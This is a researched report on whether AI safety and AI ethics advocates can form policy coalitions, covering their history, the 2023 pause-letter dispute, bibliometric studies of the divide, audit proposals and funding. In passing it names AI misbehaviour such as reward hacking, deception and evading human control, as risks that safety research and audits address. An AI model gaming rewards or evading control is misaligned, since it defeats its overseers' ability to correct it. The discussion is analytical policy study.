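# Coalitions between AI safety and AI ethics advocates: what policy they have produced and whether it lasts

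## The two communities, the distance between them, and how to judge a coalition

AI safety and AI ethics are two fields of research and advocacy that deal with harm from artificial intelligence. People in AI safety worry mainly about severe harm from highly capable systems, including through deliberate misuse and the loss of human control, while people in AI ethics worry mainly about harm from AI already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. Members of both want governments to regulate AI companies, yet many have treated each other as rivals for money, attention and influence. Some argue that the two could win better policy together through what theorists call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. Since 2023, lawmakers and officials in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have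 produced enough rules and institutions for a first test of that idea.

### Where the two fields came from

AI safety began mostly outside universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, it grew from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to academic readers with a thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. The same year, a group of researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which gave the field a technical agenda. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) lists the five problems in that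 agenda: harmful side effects, reward hacking (a system scores well in a way its designers never intended), supervision of systems too capable for people to check directly, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions change.

The field also has a moral background, which Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, trace to effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (the view that people in the far future should weigh heavily in present choices) and the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). They describe a community held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. Many researchers publish first on two of those forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. One of the field's newer organisations is METR, a non-profit that tests frontier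 models, the most capable general AI models of their day. Much of the money comes from a few donors with ties to effective altruism. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has spent more than $205 million on work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

AI ethics took shape around decisions that computers were already making or informing. NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, a 2014 workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, raised concerns about employment, healthcare, education and policing. The workshop series led to a full conference, FAT* (2018), whose organisers expected more than 450 people at New York University's law school and drew speakers from law, statistics and the social sciences as well as computer science. The conference is now called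 FAccT. ACM FAccT's *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency* still lists credit, insurance, parole and immigration as areas where an algorithm can entrench bias and impede due process. A sister conference on AI, ethics and society, AIES, also dates from 2018. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field gained momentum once deployed systems began to do visible, documented harm. Its better-known organisations include the AI Now Institute, Data & Society, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where the computer scientist Timnit Gebru works.

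*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) identifies a basic factual disagreement between the two groups. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems they cannot control, while ethics researchers generally think the chance of that in the foreseeable future is negligible. Much of the quarrel over urgency and funding follows from this difference. Biased hiring software can look like a smaller problem to people who take loss of control seriously, while those who dismiss that risk see talk of extinction as a distraction from people who need help now. The groups also differ in values. Safety researchers lean utilitarian and count future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. But the paper also finds plenty of common ground. People on both sides distrust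 companies to police themselves, and they support many of the same policy proposals.

The labels are part of the dispute. A wrongful arrest after a faulty face match is a safety problem for the person arrested, and longtermism is a position in ethics. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a conception of AI safety that includes bias, misinformation and privacy, and they reject arbitrary lines between kinds of harm. They may well be right about the concept, but the labels still refer to two groups of people with different conferences and funders, and a study of coalitions has to distinguish between those groups.

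### The quarrel of 2023

The tension was several years old when it reached the newspapers in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a safety organisation, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). FLI counts 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, an auditing system, liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research.

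In their first footnote they cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models by Gebru, Emily Bender and others. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, that they agreed with several of the recommendations and had themselves proposed watermarking two years earlier. But they said the signatories had buried sensible ideas under fearmongering about imaginary digital minds, and had ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power. They asked for rules that would make companies disclose their training data and model architectures. They also wanted the people AI affects most, such as migrants, gig workers, artists and content moderators, to have a say in decisions about it, rather than leaving those decisions to technology executives or to academics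 who depend on Silicon Valley's money. Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's four listed authors, was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The two groups differed less in their demands than in their tone. Both wanted synthetic media to be marked and companies to be held accountable for what they build. But the FLI signatories did not address labour conditions, and Gebru and her co-authors were not interested in a pause.

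The argument widened over the summer. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, researchers complained that focusing on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to people whom AI affects today. In June, Nature's editors argued in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* that doomsday talk feeds an arms race between nations, helps technology firms fend off regulation and lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines* by defending attention to existential risk.

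Others tried to avoid choosing between the two concerns. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and asked for a sociotechnical one, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, wrote from the safety side that concern about catastrophe is no reason to stop talking about present harms. In October, FLI joined Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, in an open letter asking for three US policies against both current and future harms. A month later, Lazar helped bring safety and fairness researchers together at a Stanford meeting, recorded in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

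The suspicion persisted even after US Vice President Kamala Harris, on 1 November 2023, defined AI safety broadly enough to include threats to individuals and vulnerable groups as well as to humanity. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023), the policy director of Data & Society, noted that the speech gave present harms due attention but still tied policymaking to the AI safety community's vocabulary.

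### Who is actually in an "AI coalition"

Broad coalitions on AI now appear every few months, but most include only one of the two communities. Their other members are unions and child-safety, consumer, faith and artists' groups, which campaign on AI but belong to neither research community. The frequency of these coalitions therefore does not show that the safety and ethics communities have closed the distance between them.

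*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 drew a remarkably wide political range of signatories, including Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, but it is weak evidence that safety and ethics researchers have reconciled. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, announced it for FLI as the work of faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions, progressive advocates and "AI thought leaders". The organisations listed in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) fit that description. They include safety groups such as FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Public Citizen. The list does not include AI Now, DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League or Data & Society, although several small bodies with "ethics" in their names endorsed the declaration, and Meredith Whittaker, the president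 of the Signal Foundation, did so as an individual.

The same is true of campaigns led by others. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) covers the launch of the Alliance for a Better Future, which unites conservative groups with advocates of children's online safety. In the ethics community, AI Now helped to organise a "People's AI Action Plan" in July 2025 with more than 90 organisations. The AI Now Institute's *White House unveils sweeping plan to win global AI race through deregulation* mentions unions, environmental-justice groups and consumer groups among them. When safety advocates debate coalitions, as in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, they mostly have in mind partners who are worried about jobs, children and data centres.

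A cross-community coalition consists of organisations or people from both research communities who coordinate on a shared policy demand. Groups that independently ask for similar things do not form one. Readers therefore usually can't tell whether a "coalition" in a headline includes both communities without checking the names.

### How far apart the researchers are

Two research teams have tried to measure the divide. Both counted academic papers, so their results bear on researchers more than on campaigners.

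Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025. For ethics, they took the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES, 1,775 papers. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they drew the other 1,780 papers from an earlier collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly its writers engage with the other field's positions, and again on how far they integrate the two fields' concerns into one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high and scores of 1 and 2 as low, so the two scales together give four modes.

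Disengagement is low on both, since writers stay within their own field and don't engage with the other. In radical confrontation, they engage with the other field's positions to discredit them. In compartmentalized coexistence, they cover topics from both fields without examining where they conflict. In critical bridging, they address the disagreements openly and still produce something that serves both fields, such as a common problem definition or a governance proposal. Nineteen papers had no full text online, which left 3,536 to classify.

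| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

So 95.4% of the papers fall under disengagement, which means the two fields mostly ignore each other in print. Open hostility is the rarest category in the table, which may surprise people who followed the quarrel in 2023.

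In the remainder, ethics researchers are more than four times as likely as safety researchers to confront the other side, for instance by arguing that fear of losing control assumes abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety researchers more often coexist or bridge. Part of this difference reflects how often each field mentions the other, since 75% of ethics papers never refer to safety and 60% of safety papers never refer to ethics. Among papers that do refer to the other field, bridging is about equally common on both sides (4.8% of ethics papers, 5.4% of safety papers), but confrontation is much more common in ethics (5.5% against 0.9%). A field that thinks its rival is taking its funding and audience has more reason to argue, so this gap shouldn't be read as ill will on one side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also accept that confrontation can usefully expose whose evidence counts and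 who decides.

They also find that researchers in both fields study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, poor disclosure of data, malicious use and weak governance, though for different reasons. On governance, for example, ethics researchers look for someone to hold liable, while safety researchers want to know that the system is technically reliable. The fields come closest on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values, where a safety method raises the ethical question of whose values to use. Technical work on robustness hardly crosses over, appearing in about a fifth of the disengaged papers and none of the 59 bridging ones.

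Public oversight, including audits and incident reports, comes up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from the safety side but only one of the 21 from the ethics side. It also comes up in 7 of the 26 confrontational ethics papers, so some of the ethics researchers least friendly to AI safety share its interest in such oversight. The numbers are small, but a policy coalition could build on this kind of overlap.

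A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, did the scoring behind the headline figure. The two researchers then scored 272 of the papers: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, plus 100 chosen at random from those it had classed as disengaged. Their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if they found the reasons justified. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures are not an independent check, because the researchers had by then seen the model's reasons.

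The random sample is also small, about 3% of the papers that the model called disengaged. If the model was wrong about just 2% of all the papers it called disengaged, some 67 papers would be missing from the other modes, more than the whole bridging group. The broad finding would still hold, but the exact counts of 72, 59 and 32, and the comparisons between them, are less certain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they forced the literature into two fields, excluded "sociotechnical AI safety" as a category, and did not study funding, lobbying or arguments on social media and web forums.

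Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship among AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They used the keywords to label each paper, and then each author, as safety, ethics or mixed. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links join people with the same label. A chain of five or fewer co-authorship links connects 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels in the same network are shuffled at random.

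That last comparison is the cleanest evidence in the study, and it shows a real but moderate gap. Roytburg and Miller put more emphasis on another result. They find that 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities run through the best-connected 1% of authors, and that this share drops to zero once they delete the top 100 authors. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the top 1% of the 4,564 authors is about 46 people and deleting 100 removes all of them. The share falls to zero in the shuffled networks too. Before any deletion, 52.9% of the paths in the shuffled networks run through the top 1%, so the real network relies on its hubs only a little more than chance would predict.

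The study classifies 51% of the authors in its network as "mixed", which seems inconsistent with two completely separate communities. But a single stray keyword is enough to make a paper mixed, so the figure doesn't prove that these authors bridge the two communities. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much safety work first appears.

Some of the distance may come more from researchers' training than from the split between safety and ethics. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from across both fields and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a professional body for both communities. Technical researchers valued studies with human participants less, and worked across disciplines less often, than those in governance, philosophy and the social sciences. People in the group disagreed about what counts as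 evidence even though they had chosen to attend a joint conference.

The two communities can still cooperate on policy, since people who never cite one another can sign the same letter to a legislature. Of the four modes, coexistence is probably the closest to a working coalition. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh grant that it can hold a broad alliance together and give regulators a united front. But they also warn that it leaves questions between the fields unanswered, and that either side can borrow the other's concerns as cover without changing its own priorities.

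### Four questions for every case

Whether such an alliance gets results is a matter for case evidence, and the same four questions apply each time.

1. Who joined from each side? The answer has to consist of names. A safety group that wins a bill with a teachers' union and a church network may have done excellent politics, but the win is not evidence about cooperation between safety and ethics.
2. Which text or decision can an outsider trace to them? The best evidence is a clause that lawmakers added after a joint submission, or a legislator who credits the groups by name. It counts for much less that a coalition asked for something and later got it.
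3. What else could explain the result? Companies lobby, scandals break, and governments copy one another. A determined legislator may have wanted the bill all along.
4. What survived to December 2026?

A durable policy is a rule or institution that keeps its legal force, its main duties and its funding after a change of government or an organised attempt to undo it. It must keep all three, because an agency can survive in name after losing its budget, and a statute can remain law after legislators have postponed or severely weakened its duties. A law that nobody has tried to repeal is untested, so it does not yet count as durable, however secure it looks.

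Most of the laws in these cases are too recent to judge over the long run. The earliest measure, President Biden's executive order on AI, dates from 30 October 2023, barely three years before the cut-off. Some of the statutes have not yet been through a change of government.

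## Arguments for and against joining forces

Two years before the quarrel over the pause letter, Stix and Maas (2021) argued in *Bridging the Gap* that such quarrels would reduce both sides' influence. They wrote of "near-term" and "long-term" concerns rather than ethics and safety, but meant roughly the same two groups. Charlotte Stix was then coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Matthijs Maas worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

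### Why unity might matter

Stix and Maas assume that a community has much more influence on policy when it is united than when it splits into subgroups. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts whom policymakers trust on a technical subject. If the members fight in public and act as if only one faction can get officials' attention, officials may see them as ordinary interest groups and discount all of them.

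Timing makes this more harmful. In 2021 AI policy was a young field, so its members could still influence which problems governments noticed and which legal tools they used. Stix and Maas expected that influence to shrink as public perceptions and commercial interests settled. They also feared that other groups would organise faster and entrench a picture of AI as an arms race between nations. By July 2025 the White House was presenting its AI policy as a plan to win a global race, which supports their fear.

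The last step is to show that the disagreements needn't prevent cooperation. Some are about values, and others are about evidence, such as how much uncertainty people should tolerate before they act, or whether we can learn anything about far more capable systems from the failures of today's. Stix and Maas think the most important disagreements are practical, and concern whether any rule written now will still matter once the technology has changed. They answer that present problems affect how vulnerable a society will be later, and that old rules are often the second-best tool for a new problem, and using them is better than waiting years for the best one. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) develops the first point by proposing ways that harms from existing systems could worsen other threats to humanity's survival. Ethics advocates may dislike this argument,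 since it makes the suffering of people today matter partly because it affects the odds of a later catastrophe.

The whole argument depends on the assumption about united fronts. Political scientists have studied lobbying coalitions in other fields, but Stix and Maas support the assumption mainly with three historical examples, which are weaker evidence than they appear.

### Agreeing on a measure and not on the reasons

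The idea of an incompletely theorized agreement comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) argues that law is possible among people who disagree about basic values because they often agree on a result, and on a modest reason for it, without settling the deeper theory. For example, people can vote for a law that protects endangered species without agreeing on whether the right reason is a duty to nature, the need for stable ecosystems, or the chance that an obscure plant might one day yield a medicine. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) adds that when people can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

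One of his examples is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for criminal punishment. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, and others to choose sentences that deter. The members could not agree on a ranking, and nobody had the data to set sentences by their deterrent effect. So they started from the average sentences that judges had handed down, and gave specific reasons wherever they departed from those averages.

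The term "incompletely theorized agreement" covers agreements of very different quality, and the difference matters for coalitions. Nearly everyone accepts racial equality as a principle, but many of the same people disagree about affirmative action. Similarly, legislators may create an agency by agreeing that its rules should be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety". Sunstein observes that in such cases, people who were not parties to the agreement have to work out what it means. He is mostly interested in the opposite situation, where judges agree on who wins a case and on a narrow reason why, but disagree about everything more general.

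Rivals can join forces without recanting, which is much of the attraction. When a court decides a case on narrow grounds, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", in Sunstein's phrase, because the court has not rejected their whole outlook. The events of March 2023 fit this argument rather well. Gebru and her co-authors might have found it easier to support the recommendations they shared with the pause letter if the letter had left out its passages about powerful digital minds.

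But Sunstein developed the idea for judges, and advocates work under different conditions. Judges have to decide the case in front of them, sit with the same colleagues for years and treat earlier decisions as fixed points. An advocacy group can leave a coalition at any time, and no precedent binds it to its earlier positions. Sunstein thinks such agreements also occur in legislatures, and gives laws on endangered species and labour unions as examples. He also points out that grand theories are not taboo in politics and that they helped drive the women's and environmental movements. He does not treat agreement as proof of a good result, since people can agree on a bad rule.

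Stix and Maas recommend an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons, when a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. They suggest using it in four areas: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, the military use of AI, AI-driven disinformation, and tools that let companies or governments steer what people see and believe. The reasons differ most in the last area. People focused on the present may want strict privacy rules because of commercial surveillance, while people focused on the far future may want them because one generation could use such tools to fix its values in place for all later ones.

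### A worked example: mandatory outside audits

Suppose a bill would require every developer of a frontier model to hire an independent auditor and publish a summary of the findings. Safety advocates want this because a company racing to release a product has a reason not to look hard for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or evading human control. Ethics advocates want it because people whom a system treats unfairly usually can't inspect it themselves, and because companies have a poor record of disclosing bias or the origin of their data. Both groups can sign a letter asking for independent audits without agreeing on how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

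Then someone has to write down what the auditor tests for.

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023) notes that there is no official standard for which social impacts to evaluate or how. It proposes seven categories for a base model alone, including stereotypes, cultural values, unequal performance across groups, and privacy. A safety researcher's list would start with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. An audit has limited time and money, so running tests from one list leaves less for tests from the other.

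The two sides would also send auditors to different places. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that even well-run tests of a model cannot prevent harm by themselves, because harm depends on the people and organisations that use it. An auditor who took this view would visit a hospital or employer using the model, months after its release. A safety auditor would mostly want to examine the model itself, before anyone outside the company can use it. Calling both "safety" audits makes this difference harder to see. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, points out that the 2022 White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights put independent audits under the heading of safe and effective systems, and included discrimination and bias among the harms to be addressed under that heading.

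The two camps also disagree about whether such an audit can work at all. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that a system meant to do anything is inherently unsafe because "one cannot design appropriate tests" to determine its proper uses (quoted in Jaiswal, 2025, *The TESCREAL Bundle*). If they are right, no general-purpose model could pass an audit, and an audit law would mostly give companies a misleading seal of approval. Safety researchers whose job is to test such models would find that hard to accept.

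A joint demand for "independent audits" is closer to agreement on a principle than on a specific measure. Stix and Maas call an agreement that reaches only vague principles the worst of both worlds, because it discourages the two groups from arguing about their differences and produces no policy. Their example of a concrete agreement is a certification scheme with "safety tests X, Y, Z", but the two groups would disagree about which tests to include.

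If the coalition's bill requires audits but doesn't list what they must check, a regulator or a standards committee will write the list, probably with a good deal of help from the companies. The coalition could instead follow Sunstein's working rule of getting more particular and write both sides' lists into the bill. But a legislator under pressure could then keep one list and delete the other, and the side whose list survives would have to decide whether to oppose a bill that gives it what it wanted. Some measures are harder to split in this way. A single clause protecting employees who report dangers at an AI company would cover both a hidden discrimination problem and a hidden weapons problem. Such clauses are probably a safer basis for an alliance than audits.

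Stix and Maas acknowledge other weaknesses in their own recommendation. Partners who don't discuss their underlying disagreements may not know which future question will divide them, so their agreement can collapse without warning. A quick deal on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer another. The recommendation also assumes that AI policy is urgent, which others could dispute.

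### Three historical examples

Stix and Maas offer one case where they think division hurt a field, and two where cooperation helped.

Nanotechnology is an example of a divided field. In 2003 the engineer Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley argued in print over whether machines could assemble objects molecule by molecule. Stix and Maas draw on later research which found that popular media turned open questions into a battle between two camps. They conclude that the field missed an opportunity to engage politicians in responsible development. That may be true, but they don't identify a policy that failed because of the dispute. In December 2003, the month the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law that funded nanotechnology research and required attention to its ethical, legal and environmental effects. The dispute evidently did not stop Congress from acting, though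 a united field might have won stronger terms.

Their second example is the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where biologists set shared standards for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. Stix and Maas credit the participants' openness with stimulating public interest and giving policymakers something concrete to discuss. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the following year. But Asilomar was a meeting of one community. Most of the roughly 140 participants were molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and some invited journalists. Environmental and public-interest groups were not represented, nor were the technicians who would handle the organisms or the people who lived near the laboratories. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, although Stix and Maas list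 worry about reshaping life among the reasons for the meeting.

The narrow range of participants at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA probably made agreement easier, but it left public concerns unresolved. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at local universities until a board of residents had reviewed them. The AI equivalent of Asilomar would be a conference of safety engineers held without inviting their critics. Gebru and colleagues objected to much the same kind of exclusion in 2023.

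The third example concerns defences against nuclear missiles. Early plans for international control of atomic weapons failed in the 1940s. Over the next two decades, natural and social scientists formed a network to oppose anti-ballistic missile systems. According to Stix and Maas, its members remained in close agreement on concrete goals, presented the issue to the public in ethical terms, and built ties with American officials and Soviet scientists. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences.

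The scientists' network is the best of the three examples, because it had a clear demand and the governments adopted it. Cost, doubts about whether the defences would work, and a general thaw between the superpowers also help to explain the result. The scientists also seem to have agreed on the theory of deterrence behind the policy. They held that one side's shield gives the other a reason to build more missiles, and they were spreading that view. The AI proposal is meant for people who have no such common theory.

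The treaty lasted thirty years, far longer than any AI law has so far, and survived several changes of US administration and the end of the Soviet Union. But the coalition's success did not protect it from a later president with the legal power to leave. President Bush wanted to build the defences that the treaty prohibited, so he gave notice under its withdrawal clause, and the United States left in June 2002.

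None of these examples involves two rival camps setting aside a continuing disagreement to win a measure they both wanted. The examples provide some support for the idea that experts do better when they agree, but much less evidence about experts who disagree.

### Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Critics on the ethics side most often cite distraction as a reason not to join forces. In reply to the pause letter, Gebru and colleagues wrote, "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse." *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee shared this worry. The committee considered fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, including cyberattacks and child sexual abuse material. It did not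 rule out catastrophe, but thought it less likely.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the argument that talk of existential risk inflates hype and investment, and so draws attention away from present harms. The argument requires that hype has grown, that the talk caused the growth, and that the growth crowded out work on present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation for the link between hype and the talk, which is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rush of investment then made people worry about catastrophe. It also finds that companies openly express strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands. These are fair challenges to a causal claim that critics often assert without much support, but they don't show that it is false.

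Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants in the three treatment groups each read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential threats, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that only the topic would differ between the treatment groups.

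Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely those outcomes are within ten years and how large their impact would be. If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who have just read about extinction should give lower ratings to immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P value |
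|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
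| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance.

Only one of the seven results on immediate harms suggests that reading about existential threats distracts people from those harms. In the second study, people who read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of the usual threshold for significance after adjustment. The third study, which had more participants, did not reproduce this result. In the first study, headlines about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of distraction. Participants in every group of the third study also rated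 immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Among news readers, then, worry about existential threats does not seem to reduce worry about immediate harms.

A survey participant can rate both kinds of harm a nine, but a legislative committee has limited staff, money and floor time, so work on frontier models leaves less for hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks, which forces a choice, but they tested the distraction hypothesis on the separate ratings. Five headlines are also a weak influence compared with years of meetings with professional lobbyists. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

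At that level the evidence is thinner and more favourable to the critics. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson noted in *AI safety on whose terms?* that large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety research in 2023 while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current systems. In the same year the UK government put £100 million into a new taskforce on foundation models. Both facts are consistent with the distraction argument, but they have other possible explanations, since technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff at the time and the government might never have spent the taskforce's money on discrimination. A proper test would compare hearings, staff and enforcement budgets for each kind of harm before and after extinction became a respectable subject. Without such a test, the best evidence comes from individual laws, where one can check whether provisions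 on present harms disappeared as provisions on catastrophic risk were added.

### Who pays, and who sets the agenda

A coalition between a rich partner and a poor one may end up serving the rich one's interests. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters in 2023 that the pause letter advanced "a set of priorities and a narrative on AI" that served the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, to which the Musk Foundation was a major donor. Gebru and Torres make a broader charge, which Jaiswal summarises as a handful of current and former billionaires putting tens of billions of dollars behind a cluster of ideologies that favours building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people across most tasks. That figure covers support for a much wider movement than AI safety advocacy, including people who oppose regulation.

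Figures for philanthropy are patchy, and donors don't sort their grants into "safety" and "ethics". On the safety side, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds. It also projects a further $40 billion a year, which would depend on two AI companies listing on the stock market. The donors could spend that money on other causes. Some of the existing money goes to media coverage. In October 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the safety movement would fund coverage of AI.

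Funding for work on present harms has also grown. In September, Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call for projects in which workers, students, teachers or artists decide how AI should affect them. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) describes the initiative as the work of ten philanthropies. Those foundations pledged $500 million over five years when they launched it in October 2025. The pledge averages about $100 million a year, in the same range as Coefficient Giving's $205 million since January 2024. But the call covers education, labour and culture, so a large share of the money may go to wider allies rather than to researchers who study discrimination or surveillance. The safety side also has other large donors. It therefore probably has more money, but the gap is hard to measure and may be smaller than critics assumed in 2023.

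The source of the money may matter more than the amount. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how much of the field's funding would survive a crash in the value of AI companies. He names those companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation as funders exposed to such a crash, and suspects that the big individual donors also have much of their wealth tied up in AI. A good part of the safety community's budget therefore depends on the value of the firms that a coalition would try to restrain. This lends some support to the earlier complaint by Gebru and her co-authors about academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money. But donors don't necessarily dictate positions, and several groups with safety funding have fought AI companies hard.

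Unequal funding would do the most harm at the stage where the audit example broke down, when the details are settled. Campaigners can win a broad principle with volunteers and a good letter, but somebody then has to attend two years of technical meetings on what the principle requires, and the group that can pay staff will be there. An ethics organisation that joins a coalition therefore has good reason to ask who will draft the details and who will pay its people to stay until the end.

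### Do their values allow it?

Better terms would not win over some critics, who object to what their potential partners stand for. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping belief systems, including transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to enhance themselves), effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these beliefs to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. In the summary on DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the push for AGI harms marginalised groups and centralises power "while using the language of 'safety' and 'benefiting humanity' to evade accountability". On this view, safety organisations contribute to the harms that an ethics coalition exists to address.

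*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* includes a related charge that wealthy parties in the global North use existential risk to keep "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the acronym is informative. The objection has force for coalition-building because the label groups people with opposite policy demands. Jaiswal's list of its influential figures includes both Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI companies to be left alone. A legislator or possible ally can't tell from a shared intellectual ancestry which of the two will support an audit bill. Gebru and Torres themselves accept that not everyone who works on AGI holds these beliefs.

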